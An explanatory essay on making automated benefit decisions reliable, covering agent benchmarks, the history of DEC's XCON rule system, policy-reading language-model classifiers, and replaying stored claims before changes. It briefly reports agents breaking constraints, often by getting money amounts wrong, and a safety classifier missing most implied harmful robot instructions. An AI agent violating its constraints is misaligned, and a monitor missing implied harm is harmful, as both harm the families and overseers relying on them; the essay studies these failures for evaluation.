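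The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, each run with one software set-up, and models released since, such as GPT-6 Astra, may do better. The distinctions hold regardless of any particular model's score.

The researchers also measured safety, meaning how often an agent breaks a constraint and how much harm results. They kept it out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. The housing office handles urgent claims separately for the same reason. Recent models broke fewer constraints. The most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, which is a concern for an office that pays benefits.

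Rabanser and colleagues point out that agent benchmarks typically report one accuracy figure from a single run. That figure isn't enough to tell system A from system B. A housing office choosing between two models would learn more by running each one several times on a hundred of the office's own claims.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they deploy an agent, setting them higher the less a person reviews its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a good assistant but would be a poor choice to handle claims alone.

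### How XCON outgrew its rules

XCON, a rule-based program that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure computers, has the best-documented history of a decision system that people kept adding to. DEC's customers chose from hundreds of components, and many orders lacked a part or combined parts that didn't work together. XCON, originally called R1, completed each order and drew diagrams of where each component went.

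McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that the program grew from about 250 rules in April 1979 to 750 that September. Adding rules was easy at first. When a factory asked for special configurations for large customers, the developers added about 100 rules and changed almost none of the existing ones.

But extending the program in small steps made its rules repetitive and hard to follow. In 1980 the team rewrote the whole program in a newer version of its language. They reduced it to about 500 rules, partly by removing redundancy and replacing groups of special cases with general rules. The new version had some new abilities even with fewer rules, but by December it was back up to 850.

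*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules after seven years, with about half changing every year. That is roughly 60 changed rules a week. The program still performed well, but it was getting harder to change.

Interactions between rules were one source of difficulty. When several rules matched a situation, XCON's language generally applied the most specific one, so a new rule could displace an old one in some cases without anyone editing the old one.

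The housing office could run into the same problem. Suppose the council lets families subtract childcare costs from their average income. A family of three with an average income of 2,100 and childcare costs of 300 now counts as earning 1,800, which is below the limit of 2,000, so it qualifies. Later the council tries to help families facing eviction by adding a rule that counts only their last month's income. The same family is facing eviction and earned 2,050 last month. If the program applies the eviction rule instead of the childcare rule, it will refuse the family because 2,050 is over the limit. Each rule works when tested alone, and the trace of the refusal is faithful, but the family loses the benefit because of a rule meant to help it.

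The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of rules. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and XCON's 6,200 form about 19 million. Most of those pairs never interact, because XCON's developers grouped the rules by subtask. Rosenthal, writing about a rule-based system for Hubble Space Telescope proposals, also suggests dividing the rules so that a maintainer needs to know as little as possible to change one. The division has to follow real boundaries in the work, though. Rules about childcare and eviction, for example, can interact when one family has both problems, even though the subjects look separate.

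Many rules also didn't state their purpose. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) identifies this as a major reason why people struggle to understand and modify large rule bases, and calls XCON's maintenance a "nightmare". Clancey had found the same problem in MYCIN when he tried to use it for teaching. At DEC it repeatedly slowed maintenance, because whoever changed a rule first had to work out what it was for.

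Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that DEC put over 50 person-years into developing the program, and that fixing one fault could mean redesigning a whole set of rules because of how they interacted with earlier ones. Polit, a DEC employee, says in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from the university that built the program before they could maintain it themselves.

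XCON was nevertheless a success. By 1986 it configured more than 97% of orders for the computers it was built for, and Bobrow and colleagues judged it well worth its high maintenance cost. Its history is a reason to budget for maintaining an inspectable system, not a reason to avoid having one. The housing office's system is easy to extend because it has only three rules.

### Reading the policy at the time of decision

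In a newer design, the office writes its policy in ordinary language instead of code, and a language model reads the policy along with each case. The office can change the policy by editing the text, without writing new code or retraining the model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, works this way. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) lists it as a pair of reasoning models with public weights that classify content according to a policy the user supplies. They are built to judge text, so a housing office might use one to check letters to applicants, but it would need another system with a similar design to decide claims.

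*CourtGuard* (2026) includes a policy for the smaller model. One section prohibits diagnosing a medical condition without stating uncertainty or advising the reader to see a professional, and allows general information with a clear disclaimer. The model answers 1 if the text breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Anyone who can write office guidance could write or revise such a policy.

The model's accuracy in applying a policy depends heavily on how plainly a case falls under it. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reports that, in a test with robot instructions, the larger model missed 69% or 74% of harmful instructions, depending on the policy, when the harm was implied rather than stated. The model flagged none of the harmless instructions. The test used an extremely strict threshold for flagging, which probably increased the misses, and robot instructions are very different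 from benefit claims. Still, much of what matters in a claim is also implied, as when a letter mentions that the landlord has "run out of patience".

Some of the model's verdicts in that test also changed between identical runs, which would not happen with a rule program, so the researchers ran the model three times and took the majority verdict.

Plain language also does not remove the interactions between rules that troubled XCON's maintainers. The childcare and eviction rules still conflict in a written policy, but the model has to settle the conflict each time it reads them, and it may do so differently for two families. An error in a coded rule at least affects every matching family the same way. Rabanser and colleagues also found that rewording a task can change a model's behavior. They did not reword policies, but an editor who tidies up a paragraph of guidance might likewise change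 some decisions without meaning to.

### Replaying old cases before a change

Whichever design the office uses, it needs to find out what a change does before the change affects families. DEC did an early version of this in 1979, when six experts checked XCON's output on the 50 most recent orders, ten at a time. They found 12 mistakes, and the developers fixed each fault and reran the failed orders with the next ten.

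For the housing office, a fuller procedure could go as follows:

1. Before changing anything, caseworkers write down which kinds of claim the change should affect and how.
2. The office runs the old and new versions on the same stored claims, using the documents as they stood when each decision was made.
3. A program compares the two decisions on each claim, and also the facts and rules cited for them.
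4. Caseworkers review the differences, and any claims that should have changed but didn't.
5. Someone with the authority to do so approves the exact version that passed, for stated kinds of claim, or refuses.

If the system contains a language model, the office should also run the old version twice. Suppose the two runs differ on 1% of 10,000 stored claims. Then about 100 differences between the old and new versions could be ordinary variation, and a caseworker who investigates them all will waste days looking for an effect of the new rule.

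Comparing reasons catches faults that comparing decisions would miss:

| Decision | Facts and rules cited | What the office should do |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Check a small sample |
| Same | Different | Find out why, because other claims may now go wrong |
| Different | Different, as the change intended | Confirm that the new decision is right |
| Different | Different in some other way, or the same | Hold the change until someone can explain it |

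For a rule program, the office compares two derivation trees. A model's written reasons will vary in wording even when nothing important has changed, and they may not be what produced the decision. The office should therefore also change inputs such as income and postcode in some stored claims and compare how each version of the model responds.

Stored claims cover only what has already happened. Suppose ten families a year face eviction, and one family in ten pays for childcare. There is a 35% chance that last year's files contain no family that both faced eviction and paid for childcare. The replay would then pass the faulty eviction rule. Caseworkers should write test cases for such combinations. They also need some new claims, since old ones don't reflect changes in rents.

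DEC learned that testing a system on a small set of cases is weak evidence of its reliability. After testing XCON on 50 orders, people expected it to soon get at least 90% of orders right. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Roughly a fifth of the reports were mistaken and others concerned faulty input, but McDermott concluded that the program had processed only a tiny fraction of possible orders.

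When a system changes, only the decisions that the change could affect should need fresh approval. If the council adds an eviction rule to a rule program, the office can work out which claims the rule could affect and return those to caseworkers for a while, leaving the rest as they are. If the supplier replaces the language model, any claim could be affected, so the whole system needs fresh approval. Adding the new rule may take an afternoon in either system, but more of the existing assurance still holds for the rule program.

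The office also needs to replay cases even when it hasn't changed anything itself, because a supplier may update a model without notice or another department may change its data format. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating reliability tests over time for this reason.

### Where the design goals conflict

The choice of language for the rules involves a trade-off between verifiability and extensibility. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, a system that configured telephone equipment for AT&T. Its developers had seen what maintenance cost DEC, and wrote their product knowledge in a deliberately limited language. The language had no general way to express "or" or "not". This restriction helped keep automatic reasoning about it practical and let the software detect many contradictions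 as soon as someone entered them.

Wright and colleagues described their products within those limits without major trouble, but product rules in electronics are unusually tidy. A housing policy full of exceptions might not fit within them. A policy written in ordinary English can express any exception, but no program can reliably confirm that its paragraphs don't contradict each other.

Leaving a tested system alone is the surest way to keep it reliable, but XCON would soon have been useless if DEC had done that, because DEC's products kept changing. The council's rules will change too. An office can reduce this conflict between reliability and extensibility by grouping changes into a few releases a year, so that a thorough replay is practical each time. Some families will then wait months for a rule that would help them.

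Voting can make an answer much more reliable, but it can also make the answer harder to verify. Meyerson and colleagues' run produced more than three million model outputs for one solution. Nobody has to read those votes, because a simple program can check the final list of moves in their puzzle. When a claim depends on judgement, three votes for "this payment was a gift" are three more texts to examine, and their agreement isn't a reason why the payment was a gift.

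Two parts of reliability, consistency and error correction, also conflict. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a fault if rewording a task changes the result, while Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording a prompt on purpose so that repeated attempts don't all make the same mistake. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is consistent, but voting across its attempts can't correct the error.

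The housing office can avoid some of these trade-offs with a hybrid system, where a language model reads the documents and rules make the decision. The office can have the model read each payslip several times. When the council changes the limit, the office can edit the rules and rerun them without changing the model. When the council adds a test that the rules can't express, such as whether a family has "made reasonable efforts" to find work, the office can leave that question to caseworkers until it has enough of their decisions to test a model against.
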